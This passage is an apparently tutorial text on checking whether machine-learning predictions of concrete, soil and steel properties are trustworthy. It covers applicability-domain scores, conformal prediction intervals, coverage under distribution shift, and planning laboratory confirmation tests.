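**Convex hull.** With two inputs, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the training points. In general, a mix x is inside if it is a weighted average of training mixes:

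x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and the λs adding up to 1

A convex-hull check catches many unfamiliar combinations, but parts of the hull can contain no training data. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of points on a circle, whose hull includes the empty centre. With many inputs, the hull can also exclude ordinary mixes, because a mix falls outside if any one weighted combination of its inputs is more extreme than in the training data.

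**Distance to the nearest mixes.** The score is the average distance to the k closest training mixes, in standardised units:

d(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

*COMPASS* (2026), a system for choosing the settings of high-performance computers, uses k = 20 nearest neighbours and converts a new case's distance to a percentile of the validation-set distances. A percentile of 98 means the new case is further from the training data than 98% of the validation cases. With k = 1, a single odd training record can make an unfamiliar mix look well supported. For concrete, the k neighbours should be different mixes, because one mix tested at several ages would otherwise count as several neighbours.

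**Mahalanobis distance.** This is the distance from the centre of the training data, adjusted for correlations between inputs:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where μ is the vector of training means and Σ is the covariance matrix. For two standardised inputs z₁ and z₂ with correlation r, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − r²)

Suppose the water–binder ratio has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the superplasticizer dose has a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.6%, and the correlation between them is r = −0.9. A recipe with a ratio of 0.30 and a dose of 0.1% is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on both inputs, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 45, which gives D = 6.7. With the same ratio and a dose of 1.9%, D is only 1.5. Both recipes are the same ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the mean.

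If the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-square distribution, which gives a cutoff. With two inputs, 97.5% of mixes have a D below 2.7. He and colleagues used the same percentile for 15 inputs, a cutoff of 5.243, to remove the 61% of grid points. They call the filter heuristic because their data combine pastes, mortars and concretes and are not normally distributed. The Mahalanobis distance is smallest at the centre of the data, which in such a dataset may lie between the groups, where there are few real mixes.

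**Density of training data.** Schultz and colleagues avoid the assumption of a single centre by placing a small bump on each training record and adding the bumps together to get a density. Their dissimilarity score is

d(x) = 1 − density at x / highest density at any training record

The score is 0 where training records are most crowded and 1 where none is close enough to contribute. It depends on the width of the bumps, which the software sets automatically.

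**Disagreement within an ensemble.** An ensemble is a set of models with different random starting points or different samples of the training data. If M models predict f₁(x) to f_M(x), with average f̄(x), the score is their standard deviation:

s(x) = √[Σ(fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²/(M − 1)]

Five networks whose last segments have slopes of −60, −70, −80, −90 and −100 all return 30 MPa at a ratio of 0.60. At 0.80 they return 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10 MPa, so s rises from 0 to 3.2 MPa. Trees provide much less warning. If four trees return 30 MPa beyond their last split and a fifth, fitted without the wettest concrete, returns 34 MPa, then s is 1.8 MPa at 0.60, 0.80 and every higher ratio. Networks can also return similar values that are all wrong.

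### Setting the cutoff on held-out groups

A percentile of the training distances shows how unusual a mix is, but not how large the prediction error is likely to be. To relate distance to error, a developer needs measured errors for unfamiliar mixes.

1. Choose the largest RMSE that the intended use can tolerate.
2. Hold out whole studies or material families in turn, and refit both the model and the distance score on the rest.
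3. Save the score and the prediction error for every held-out mix.
4. Sort the mixes by score, divide them into bins of equal size and calculate the RMSE in each bin.
5. Place the cutoff where the RMSE first exceeds the tolerance.
6. Check the cutoff on further groups that played no part in steps 2 to 5.

Suppose five bins have RMSEs of 4, 5, 5, 9 and 15 MPa and the tolerance is 6 MPa. The cutoff then belongs at the top of the third bin, and two out of five held-out mixes get no usable prediction. The developer should report that share with the accuracy, because a strict cutoff can make almost any model look accurate on the few mixes that remain.

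Held-out groups matter here, as in accuracy tests, because a random split can put results for the same mix at different ages in both the training and test sets. Isolated mixes would then look easy to predict, and the cutoff would be too lenient. Step 6 uses separate groups, following the reasoning in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image classification. Once a detector has been tuned on a class of unfamiliar images, that class cannot test whether the detector recognises something new.

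Whether predictions count as in-domain also depends on the chosen error tolerance. Schultz and colleagues count a group of predictions as in-domain if its RMSE is below the standard deviation of the measured values, which is equivalent to R² above 0. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) uses the same density method to search for materials with unusual electronic properties, but limits RMSE to about half the standard deviation, equivalent to an R² of 0.75. Its cutoff was d = 0.97. For concretes as varied as Yeh's, with a standard deviation of about 16 MPa, the two rules would allow RMSEs of up to about 16 and 8 MPa. Either might be acceptable for ranking candidates, but a design value needs a tolerance in MPa based on the design's requirements.

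### How well the scores predict error

Schultz and colleagues tested their density score on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset, using four types of model. The steel-strength dataset is the closest of these to structural materials. For individual steels, they called a prediction acceptable if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean strength.

| Model | Acceptable among all predictions | Acceptable among those the check passed | Share of acceptable predictions that passed |
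|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of neural networks | 49% | 64% | 80% |
| Ensemble of linear regressions | 45% | 62% | 87% |
| Ensemble of support vector regressions | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 64% | 100% |

The check didn't help identify bad predictions for the last two models, because the best cutoff by the researchers' criterion passed almost every prediction. It was useful for the other two but still passed many bad predictions. The check worked much better when the researchers sorted predictions into groups by dissimilarity and judged each group by its RMSE. It then identified the acceptable groups perfectly for three of the four models. For the fourth, 83% of the groups it passed were acceptable.

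The difference is partly due to chance, since a model can predict an unfamiliar steel correctly by luck. Averaging over a group removes most of that luck. The score is therefore better evidence about a class of mixes than about one mix, and an engineer with a single recipe should treat a good score as a reason to consider the prediction, not as proof that it is accurate.

Disagreement among an ensemble's models also helps show which predictions are likely to have larger errors. Under the severe shifts in the study by Lawal and colleagues, the width of the neural ensemble's prediction intervals had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of its errors, compared with only 0.22 to 0.23 for two tree-based methods that predict quantiles. However, the ensemble's intervals were much too narrow for the size of its errors.

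Recognising unfamiliar inputs can be easier than predicting errors. *P-DRUM* (2025) tested models of the forces between atoms in a nickel–aluminium compound, trained on simulations at up to 1,500 K. Ensemble disagreement and nearest-neighbour distance were consistently good at identifying unfamiliar structures, including those simulated at 2,000 and 3,000 K. A jump in temperature is easy to detect, but a new source of fly ash may change the recorded inputs very little.

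### When the missing information is not an input

Distance scores use only the recorded inputs, so two materials with identical inputs get identical scores even if they behave differently. The soil data of Youwai and colleagues contain an example. Of their 2,854 Proctor tests, 96.5% used the standard compaction effort and 66 used the modified effort, which puts about 4.5 times as much energy into the soil. The researchers trained a boosted-tree model with and without compactive energy as an input.

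| Records scored | Folds | R² with energy | R² without energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,854 | Random | 0.819 | 0.794 |
| 66 modified Proctor | Random | 0.740 | −0.651 |
| All 2,854 | Grouped | 0.722 | 0.707 |
| 66 modified Proctor | Grouped | 0.457 | −0.269 |

Without energy as an input, the model's mean absolute error on the 66 soils nearly triples, to about 9% of the median density. A developer who looked only at the pooled R² might miss this and drop energy as unimportant. The model would then apply the relationship for standard compaction, so its predictions for these soils will tend to be too low. If a soil's real maximum density is 1.95 Mg/m³ and the model predicts 1.79, a contractor who reaches 95% of the prediction has reached only 87% of the real maximum.

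No distance score can detect the missing energy value, because it would give the same soil the same score under either compaction effort. A score might still flag some of these soils because they tend to be more plastic than those in the standard tests and their source doesn't report sand content. Ensemble members would all have learned mainly the standard relationship, so their predictions could agree closely and still be wrong.

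The outcome is different when the dataset has a column for a variable but its value doesn't vary in the training data. All the non-standard tests came from one source, so when that source was held out, the boosted-tree model was trained only on standard energy. Its R² for density on the held-out source was −0.490. A range check on the energy column would have flagged every non-standard test. Recording a variable can therefore be worthwhile even when it barely improves the overall score.

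Changes in the surroundings can have the same effect as a missing variable. Lawal and colleagues trained models on data from before December to convert an air-quality sensor's signals into carbon monoxide concentrations, then applied them to data from the following winter and early spring. At most 1.6% of the later readings were outside the training range on any single input, but the typical error doubled. A strength model with no data on cement chemistry has the same weakness when a plant changes its cement supplier. Such a change can be detected only if someone takes new measurements, or notices the change and knows that it matters.

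### Physical constraints as a second guard

Engineers know some things about materials that don't depend on the training data, and a developer can build this knowledge into a model. For soils, the obvious constraint is the zero-air-voids line, which Youwai and colleagues also used to find impossible published records. Models that predict density and water content separately can produce a pair above the line. The researchers' alternative predicts the density ρd first and then calculates the optimum water content from the phase relation, assuming that water fills 82% of the voids:

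w = (0.82/Gs) × (Gs/ρd − 1)

For a specific gravity Gs of 2.68 and a predicted density of 1.80 Mg/m³, the void ratio is 2.68/1.80 − 1 = 0.489 and the water content is 0.82 × 0.489/2.68 = 15.0%. Water would fill all the voids at 18.2%, so a higher water content is impossible at this density. Because the formula fixes the saturation at 82%, no predicted density can produce an impossible combination of density and water content.

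The researchers compared this with an independent formula for water content, using the same density formula for both.

| Folds | Impossible pairs of 2,720, independent | Impossible pairs, phase relation | Water-content R², independent | Water-content R², phase relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75 | 0 | 0.678 | 0.688 |
| Grouped | 98 | 0 | 0.669 | 0.666 |
| Source held out | 81 | 0 | 0.659 | 0.606 |

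The constraint removed every impossible pair, but the water contents were less accurate for soils from a source that was not in the training data. One reason is that an error in density now carries over to the water content. If the soil in the example actually has a maximum density of 1.95 Mg/m³, the same formula gives 11.5% water instead of 15.0%. The saturation of real soils also varies around 82%, with a coefficient of variation of about 11%, or 1.6 percentage points of water in this example.

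A constraint can also hide a useful warning. The pretrained network TabPFN produced one impossible pair out of 2,854 with random folds, but 41 with whole sources held out. An engineer who saw such a pair would know something was wrong. The constrained formula always gives a plausible pair, even when the density is badly wrong, so it still needs an applicability check.

For concrete, developers can use the known shape of strength gain. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, trained neural networks on Yeh's records for ages up to 15 days and tested them on the 706 older ones. Ordinary networks missed the roughly logarithmic rise in strength at later ages. The researchers then calculated the network's average prediction at each age t, keeping the recipes unchanged, and added a penalty to the training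 whenever this average departed from

a ln(t) + b

where the training also estimates a and b. Applying the penalty only at the ages in the training data gave little or no benefit at later ages. Applying it at evenly spaced ages across the wider range brought the error close to that of networks trained on all ages, even with 25 training records.

The assumed shape still has to be right for the material. The illustrative mix from the earlier example on random and grouped splits had strengths of 18 MPa at 3 days, 27 at 7 days, 38 at 28 days and 45 at 90 days. A logarithmic curve through the first two results gives 42 MPa at 28 days, much closer than the 74 MPa from a straight line in days. But at 90 days it gives 54 MPa, which is 9 MPa too high. A mix with a lot of slow-reacting fly ash could instead turn out stronger than the curve predicts.

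Weaker constraints are easier to justify but exclude fewer errors. For example, a developer could require that predicted strength never rises when water is added and nothing else changes. That would rule out the Gaussian process's prediction of 38 MPa at a water–binder ratio of 0.80, but it would allow the tree's prediction of 30 MPa, which is still 12 MPa too high.

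## Prediction intervals and whether they hold for new materials

A distance score can flag an unfamiliar mix, but an engineer also needs to know how far the laboratory result could be from the prediction. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain that result with a stated probability. A model might predict 38 MPa with a 95% interval from 29 to 47 MPa. Coverage is the share of laboratory results that fall inside their intervals. It means little without the width of the intervals, because very wide intervals can contain every result and still be useless.

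### Scatter and ignorance

A prediction interval has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is scatter that more data of the same kind can't remove, such as the difference in strength between two cylinders from one batch. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about how strength depends on the recipe, which more data can reduce. It is large for calcined-clay concretes when the dataset contains only two of them, and adding fifty more would remove much of it.

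The boundary between the two depends on the model's inputs. In the earlier equation y = f(x) + m + e, each mix departs from the average by an amount m, with a standard deviation of 5 MPa, and each test adds an error e, with a standard deviation of 2 MPa. If no input explains m, it behaves as scatter, and even a model that reproduces f(x) perfectly needs an interval of about ±11 MPa to cover 95% of new mixes. Adding the cement's fineness as an input might explain part of m and allow a narrower interval.

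Leaving out either kind of uncertainty makes the interval too narrow. Boruah's *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) studied the stress that 437 steels can withstand under repeated loading. One of the methods trained 100 boosted-tree models on random resamples of the data and used the middle 90% of their predictions as the interval. The spread of those predictions reflects uncertainty about the average strength but not the scatter around it. Boruah's *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) reports that the intervals contained the measured strengths of only 65% of the test steels.

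### How models calculate an interval

A Gaussian process returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each recipe. The variance σ² combines uncertainty about the underlying relationship with test scatter, and the 95% interval is μ ± 1.96σ. In the earlier example of water–binder ratios, the estimate at 0.80 was 38.1 MPa, with a standard deviation of 7.9 MPa before test scatter. With a test scatter of 2 MPa, σ is √(7.9² + 2²) = 8.1 MPa and the interval runs from 22 to 54 MPa. This interval is wide but still misses the assumed real strength of 18 MPa.

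In a common type of ensemble, each neural network returns a strength and an estimate of the scatter. The combined variance is the average scatter variance plus the variance of the predicted strengths. The five networks in the same example predicted 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10 MPa, which have a variance of 8 (dividing by five). If each network also estimates a scatter of 2 MPa, the total variance is 8 + 4 = 12, and the 95% interval is 14 ± 6.8 MPa. This interval contains 18 MPa only because the networks' straight lines happen to stay close to the real trend.

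Quantile regression fits the two limits directly. For the upper limit of a 95% interval, the training penalty is 0.975 for each MPa a result is above the limit and 0.025 for each MPa it is below. The total penalty is smallest when about 2.5% of results are above the limit. The interval can widen where strengths vary more, but nothing in the calculation widens it where records are scarce.

None of these calculations ensures the stated coverage, even for familiar materials. Boruah tested nominal 90% intervals on randomly chosen records from Yeh's concrete table. The intervals contained 88% of the measured values with a Gaussian process and 78% with quantile regression.

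### Split conformal prediction by hand

Conformal prediction sets the width of a prediction interval from the model's errors on data not used to train it. It works with any model and doesn't assume normally distributed errors. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has six steps.

1. Divide the available results into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model to the training set and make no further changes to it.
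3. Predict each of the n calibration results and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
5. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α) and round up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. The kth smallest error is the half-width q. If k is greater than n, the interval is infinite.
6. For a new mix with prediction p, report the interval from p − q to p + q.

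Suppose a laboratory has 19 calibration mixes with one strength result each, and the sorted errors in MPa are

0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.1, 4.6, 5.2, 5.9, 7.1, 9.4

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so q is the largest error, 9.4 MPa. The interval for a prediction of 38 MPa is then 28.6 to 47.4 MPa. For a 90% interval, k is 18 and q is 7.1 MPa.

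The reasoning depends only on how the errors rank. If the new mix's error and the 19 calibration errors are all equally likely to be the largest, the new error is the largest one time in 20, and the interval misses 5% of the time. With 18 calibration errors, it would miss one time in 19, or 5.3%, which is slightly too often. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration errors.

The 95% coverage is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a laboratory has only one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that coverage can be far below the nominal level when the calibration set is small. With 19 errors, the chance that the interval covers fewer than 90% of future mixes is 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. With 199 errors, it is below 1%.

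Split conformal prediction gives every mix an interval of the same width. With conformalised quantile regression, the width can vary between mixes because the method starts from the lower and upper limits that quantile regression predicts for each mix. The developer records how far each calibration result lies outside its limits, counting distances for results inside as negative, and moves both limits outward by the kth smallest of these values.

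### Several specimens from one mix

The rank argument requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when the data points are reordered (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023, *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*). Nineteen mixes and a new mix drawn at random from the same plant's recipes are exchangeable, but several cylinders from one mix are not, because they share that mix's departure from the average.

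Suppose the 19 errors above came from only four mixes, with five cylinders from each of three mixes and four from the last. If cylinders from the same mix have almost the same error, the largest of the 19 errors is the error of the worst of the four mixes. A fifth mix has one chance in five of being worse. The supposed 95% interval therefore covers about 80% of new mixes.

Lee and colleagues correct this by giving each of K calibration mixes a total weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its specimens. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error that represents the new mix. The half-width q is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 95%, and it is finite only if K/(K + 1) is at least 0.95. The developer therefore needs at least 19 mixes, however many specimens each one has. With 19 mixes and three cylinders from each, q is the largest of 57 errors. With 39 such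 mixes, q is the 114th smallest of 117 errors, so the three largest no longer determine the width.

The same calculation applies to laboratories or studies. The one-part geopolymer data came from 12 studies. Even if a developer used all 12 for calibration and trained the model on other data, the highest coverage level that would give a finite interval for a new study would be 12/13, or 92%.

If related specimens are in both the training and calibration sets, the leakage described earlier makes the calibration errors too small. Lawal and colleagues measured this effect with repeated readings from simulated jet engines. When they calibrated on whole engines that were absent from the training data, split conformal intervals with a nominal level of 95% covered 96% of readings from new engines. When they drew calibration readings at random, coverage fell to 90% overall and to 78% in the worst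 band of remaining engine life. The intervals were also about a quarter narrower, so comparing widths alone would have favoured the faulty version. A concrete developer should likewise keep all specimens from the same mix in one set. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which predicts how materials deform under load, follows this principle by calibrating on complete loading histories.

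### Lower coverage for the strongest materials

Prediction intervals can have the right average coverage and still cover too few materials in one class. In Boruah's fatigue study, nominal 90% split conformal intervals covered 91.8% of steels overall but only 75.8% of the quarter with the highest predicted strength. The intervals had a constant width, so they were too narrow for the larger errors in that quarter. In a later paper, Boruah reports a smaller gap for concrete, with 90.2% coverage overall and 82.7% in the strongest quarter.

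Calibrating separately within each quarter of predicted strength closed the gap. For steel, coverage was between 91.7% and 93.9% in every quarter, with intervals 12% wider on average. This method needs more calibration data, because dividing about 87 steels into four groups leaves about 22 in each, and a 95% interval would need at least 19 per group. It also can't help with a new binder, since a material absent from the calibration data has no group of its own.

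Poor coverage in the worst group can be partly chance, because when each group has few results, at least one will usually look bad even if the true coverage is the same everywhere. Boruah estimates this effect with a simulation that assumes every group has the method's overall coverage. It draws random hits and misses for the actual number of test results in each group, then averages the lowest group's coverage over many draws. For split conformal prediction on the concrete data, the worst quarter fell about 8 percentage points below overall coverage on average, and chance explained 4.4 of those. Reports on small datasets should include this correction.

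All these results come from random splits, so they show how coverage varies among familiar materials. Coverage will probably be worse for a new material.

### Twelve methods under three levels of shift

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 ways of calculating 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets, including Yeh's concretes. They compared three levels of difference between the training and test data.

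- **No shift:** a random split.
- **Soft shift:** the test data lean towards one end of a physical variable but still overlap the training data. For concrete, the test records are mostly older.
- **Hard shift:** the test data come from conditions with little or no representation in training. For concrete, the models learned from results up to 28 days and predicted 281 results at later ages.

Other hard cases included buildings with more glazing, hotter days at a power plant, faster ships and a new type of engine fault. The researchers repeated every test five times and tuned the models only on data from the original conditions, as a developer would have to do.

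The table gives mean coverage over the seven datasets for eight of the methods. Width is a share of the full range of measured values. NGBoost uses boosted trees to predict a mean and a standard deviation.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
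| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal, answered cases only | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Without shift, the four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Under hard shift, mean coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. Their nominal 95% intervals therefore missed the measured value 25% to 60% of the time on average, instead of 5%.

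The kind of shift mattered more than the choice of method. Mean coverage was 0.46 on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 0.81 on the other two, where familiar inputs produced different results than before. Even the conformal Gaussian process, which had the highest mean coverage, covered every result for older concrete but only 32% of results for faster yachts. A statistical test showed no consistent difference in interval quality between the methods under hard shift, although a test on seven datasets has little power.

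Coverage fell most where point-prediction errors grew most, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Therefore, if the prediction errors for the first few measured results are much larger than the calibration errors, the intervals are probably too narrow as well.

### Why the intervals missed

The limits from tree models, like their predictions, stay constant beyond the last split. On the buildings with more glazing, the intervals from five tree-based methods contained only 2% to 4% of results, and on the faster yachts no tree-based interval contained any. Conformal calibration didn't help, because it widened the limits by an amount learned from data on which the trees were accurate. In the earlier concrete example, the tree predicts 30 MPa at a water–binder ratio of 1.00, and adding ±9.4 MPa gives an interval from 20.6 to 39.4 MPa, which doesn't include the assumed real strength of 11 MPa.

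The choice of kernel made a large difference for the Gaussian process. For ships at higher speeds, one kernel covered every result, but its intervals were twice as wide as the entire range of measured values. Tuning on lower speeds selected other kernels, and coverage fell from 100% to 80% for the ordinary version and to 54% for the conformal version. On the buildings, the same tuning procedure raised the ordinary version's coverage from 8% to 48%. Across all the tuned methods, improvement on the original data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvement under hard shift, so a developer can't choose a kernel for new conditions by checking it on old ones.

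The network ensemble's intervals tended to widen with its errors, but not by enough. A developer who has some results from the new conditions might correct this by multiplying all the widths by a larger factor. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor learned from the original data would work.

### Steels from a new source

SteelBench shows how well prediction intervals for a structural material hold as the test data move further from the training data. Volkov and colleagues used conformalised quantile regression to calculate nominal 90% intervals for tensile strength.

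| What the researchers withheld | Coverage | Mean width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

The intervals for a withheld source were only 9% wider than those for random records, although the reported R² values imply that the RMSE of the point predictions more than doubled, from about 120 to 280 MPa. A user who saw only the width would have had almost no sign that nearly two-thirds of the intervals missed the measured value.

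To get 90% intervals for new sources, a developer could calibrate on at least nine whole sources. If the errors are roughly normal with an RMSE of 280 MPa, the intervals should be about 930 MPa wide. If the developer simply predicted the overall mean for every steel, they would need to be about 1,000 MPa wide. Correct calibration would therefore make the intervals reliable, but their width would show that the model adds very little information about steels from a new source.

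Coverage on a single withheld group is a poor guide to coverage on the next one. Volkov and colleagues also simulated data with 12 groups and withheld two at random, 20 times. Coverage averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points between runs. They point out that unfamiliar inputs don't always reduce coverage, since a model's errors may be no larger there. Measurements are needed to check whether this is the case.

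### Weighting and abstention

If a new project uses more slag than the calibration data, the developer can give slag concretes more weight in calibration. The correct weight w for a mix is the frequency of such mixes in the new use divided by their frequency in the calibration data. The new mix also gets a weight, and its share of the total is

w_new/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + w_new)

If the new mix's share of the total weight exceeds 5%, the 95% interval is infinite and therefore unusable. With 19 calibration mixes and one new mix, all of weight 1, the share is exactly 5% and the interval is finite. If the new mix has a weight of 3 instead, its share is 3/22, or 14%, and the interval is infinite.

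Weighting can correct covariate shift, a change in how common each kind of mix is. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, show that it leaves concept shift uncorrected, in which the same inputs produce different results, as in the earlier example of a plant that changes its cement supplier. To estimate the weights, the developer needs recipes from the new use, but not their strengths. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, propose another way to learn weights from such data, but note that no method can guarantee coverage under an arbitrary shift.

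In the benchmark of Lawal and colleagues, weighted conformalised quantile regression abstained on an average of 85% of hard-shift cases across all datasets, and 98% across the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining was right, because errors on concretes up to 28 days old contain no information about errors on older ones.

| Concrete test data | Effective calibration sample | Abstained | Coverage when it answered |
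|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 73 | 1% | 0.95 |
| Soft shift | 38 | 26% | 0.95 |
| Hard shift | 60 | 97% | 0.67 |

The method gave limits for only about eight older concretes in each run, so 0.67 is a rough figure, but it is far below 0.95. In principle, every concrete older than 28 days should have an infinite weight. However, the software estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the original data from the new data, which can give a finite weight to an older concrete that otherwise resembles the training data. The limits for that concrete still came from trees fitted to younger ones, so continued strength gain could easily have taken its actual strength above the upper limit.

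An infinite interval always contains the measured value, so counting abstentions as successes gives a coverage of 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.67 = 0.99 on the older concretes. The method could therefore appear to exceed its 95% target even though a third of its usable intervals missed the measured value.

The effective calibration sample, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted results that would carry the same information as the weighted set. Lawal and colleagues found that a small value led to abstention under soft shift, even with the exact weights, and they recommend monitoring it. But for concrete, the value was larger under hard shift (60) than under soft shift (38), even though abstention was far more frequent under hard shift. The formula uses only the calibration weights, so the value can look adequate even when the new mix's own weight is very large. Developers should therefore report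 the abstention rate as well.

### Choosing the best mix

An optimiser also breaks exchangeability by selecting the mix that looks most favourable. Upadhye (2026), in *Releasing Low-Carbon Concrete Mixes on Model Predictions*, simulated this decision 300 times with 103 laboratory mixes. The model, a Gaussian process, was very accurate, with an RMSE of 0.9 MPa. In each simulation, the producer chose the lowest-carbon mix that the model rated at least 90% likely to reach the specified strength of 35 MPa. The model gave the chosen mixes an average probability of 98.5%, but only 72.7% of them reached that strength, compared with 97.0% of all the mixes rated at least 90% likely to do so.

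Upadhye instead keeps the model fixed, picks a candidate mix at random from those within a carbon limit, and tests other mixes to calibrate the prediction. The procedure releases the candidate only if its predicted strength minus a conformal error bound is at least 35 MPa. For a 10% failure limit, at least nine of the tested mixes must come from the same carbon-limited set. The procedure released a mix in only 14.6% of decisions, and 379 of the 394 released mixes were strong enough.

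The guarantee is weaker than that result suggests. It means that at most 10% of all decisions release a weak mix. If only 14.6% of decisions release anything, the limit alone would allow 0.10/0.146, or 68%, of the released mixes to fail. The producer also needs a plan for the decisions that release nothing. Upadhye compared policies by their carbon emissions and the cost of failures, and none that used the conformal rule performed best. Reusing a tested recipe or applying a fixed strength margin worked better.

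### Adding a few local tests

A new laboratory often has a few results before it needs further predictions, but it can't simply add them to the calibration set. The engineer chose how many local tests to run, while the amount of data from each older laboratory arose in some other way, so the new laboratory is no longer exchangeable with the others.

Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, solve this by assigning the new group the size of an older group, chosen at random from those with more results than the new one. They then remove the chosen group from calibration. They use half of the local results to help adjust the prediction and add the errors from the other half to the calibration errors. Each result the new group still lacks to reach its assigned size counts as an infinite error. With four local mixes and ten mixes from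 every older laboratory, 15 older laboratories are enough for a finite 95% interval, compared with 19 if the developer ignores the local results.

Adjusting the predictions using local tests can be the larger benefit. Suppose the model's average error varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 5 MPa, and its errors for mixes within one laboratory vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 MPa. The RMSE for a new laboratory is √(5² + 3²) = 5.8 MPa. If the developer subtracts the average error on two local mixes, the RMSE falls to √(3² + 3²/2) = 3.7 MPa.

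The method of Mallick and colleagues assumes that the new laboratory is typical and that its first results are a random sample of what follows. A producer who starts with 20% slag and gradually moves to 60% violates the second assumption. Local tests also help to check the intervals once they are in use. Volkov and colleagues suggest investigating when the running coverage of 90% intervals falls below 85%. With 20 results, this would happen about 13% of the time even if the true coverage were still 90%, so one alarm justifies more tests but doesn't prove that the model has failed.

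### A reporting template

A developer can report the evidence for an interval in six entries. The entries on the right describe an imaginary concrete model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and nominal level | One 28-day cylinder result, 95% |
| What was new in the test | Every mix; calcined clay was also absent from training and calibration |
| Calibration unit and number | 60 whole mixes, none used in training |
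| Coverage and width by material group | See the table below |
| Worst group | Calcined clay, 4 of 6 results covered |
| Abstention rate and fallback | 12% overall, 70% for calcined clay; the laboratory tests these mixes |

| Material group | Mixes tested | Abstained | Covered when answered | Mean width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cement | 60 | 0 | 57 of 60 (95%) | 18 |
| Fly ash | 50 | 2 (4%) | 45 of 48 (94%) | 20 |
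| Slag | 40 | 4 (10%) | 33 of 36 (92%) | 22 |
| Calcined clay | 20 | 14 (70%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 24 |
| All | 170 | 20 (12%) | 139 of 150 (93%) | 20 |

The overall coverage of 93% is close to the target but is weak evidence about calcined clay, which supplies only six of the 150 results. Six results are also too few to prove that the intervals fail for calcined clay. If the true coverage were 93%, a group of six would have coverage this low about 6% of the time. An engineer could use the intervals to choose trial mixes with plain cement, fly ash or slag, but should rely on laboratory tests for calcined clay.

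## Planning the laboratory tests that confirm a model

The tests described so far mostly reuse results that existed when the developer built the model. These tests can mislead even a careful developer, because months of trying inputs, filters and settings on the same data favour choices that happen to suit those data. Specimens cast after the model is final can't have influenced those choices. Casting and testing them takes weeks of laboratory work, so the developer should decide beforehand how many are needed and which results would count against the model.

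### The programme in order

1. State the use and the applicability domain: the property, specimen, age and materials, and the decision that the prediction will support.
2. Freeze the model. Save its fitted parameters, scaling values and software versions, with a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the files).
3. Fix the limits: the largest acceptable average bias, the error that counts as unsafe, the number of mixes and the number of failures allowed. List the faults that would void a test, such as a damaged mould.
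4. Choose the mixes by a written rule.
5. Record a prediction and an interval for every mix, and give the file to someone outside the project before casting starts.
6. Cast replicates of each mix, taking the mixes in random order.
7. Test them in a laboratory that supplied no training data, without showing its technicians the predictions.
8. Compare the results with the limits and report every mix, including any that the model declined to predict.

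Hiding the predictions from technicians matters because technicians have to judge whether a test result is valid. Someone who expects 38 MPa and gets 31 may look for a fault and repeat the test, but would accept 38 without checking. Each decision is reasonable, but together they bias the results towards the predictions.

Some models need a measurement from the fresh concrete, such as its slump, so the developer should record their predictions after that measurement but before anyone crushes a specimen. The plan should also specify whether the model will use the intended quantities or the weights that actually went into the mixer.

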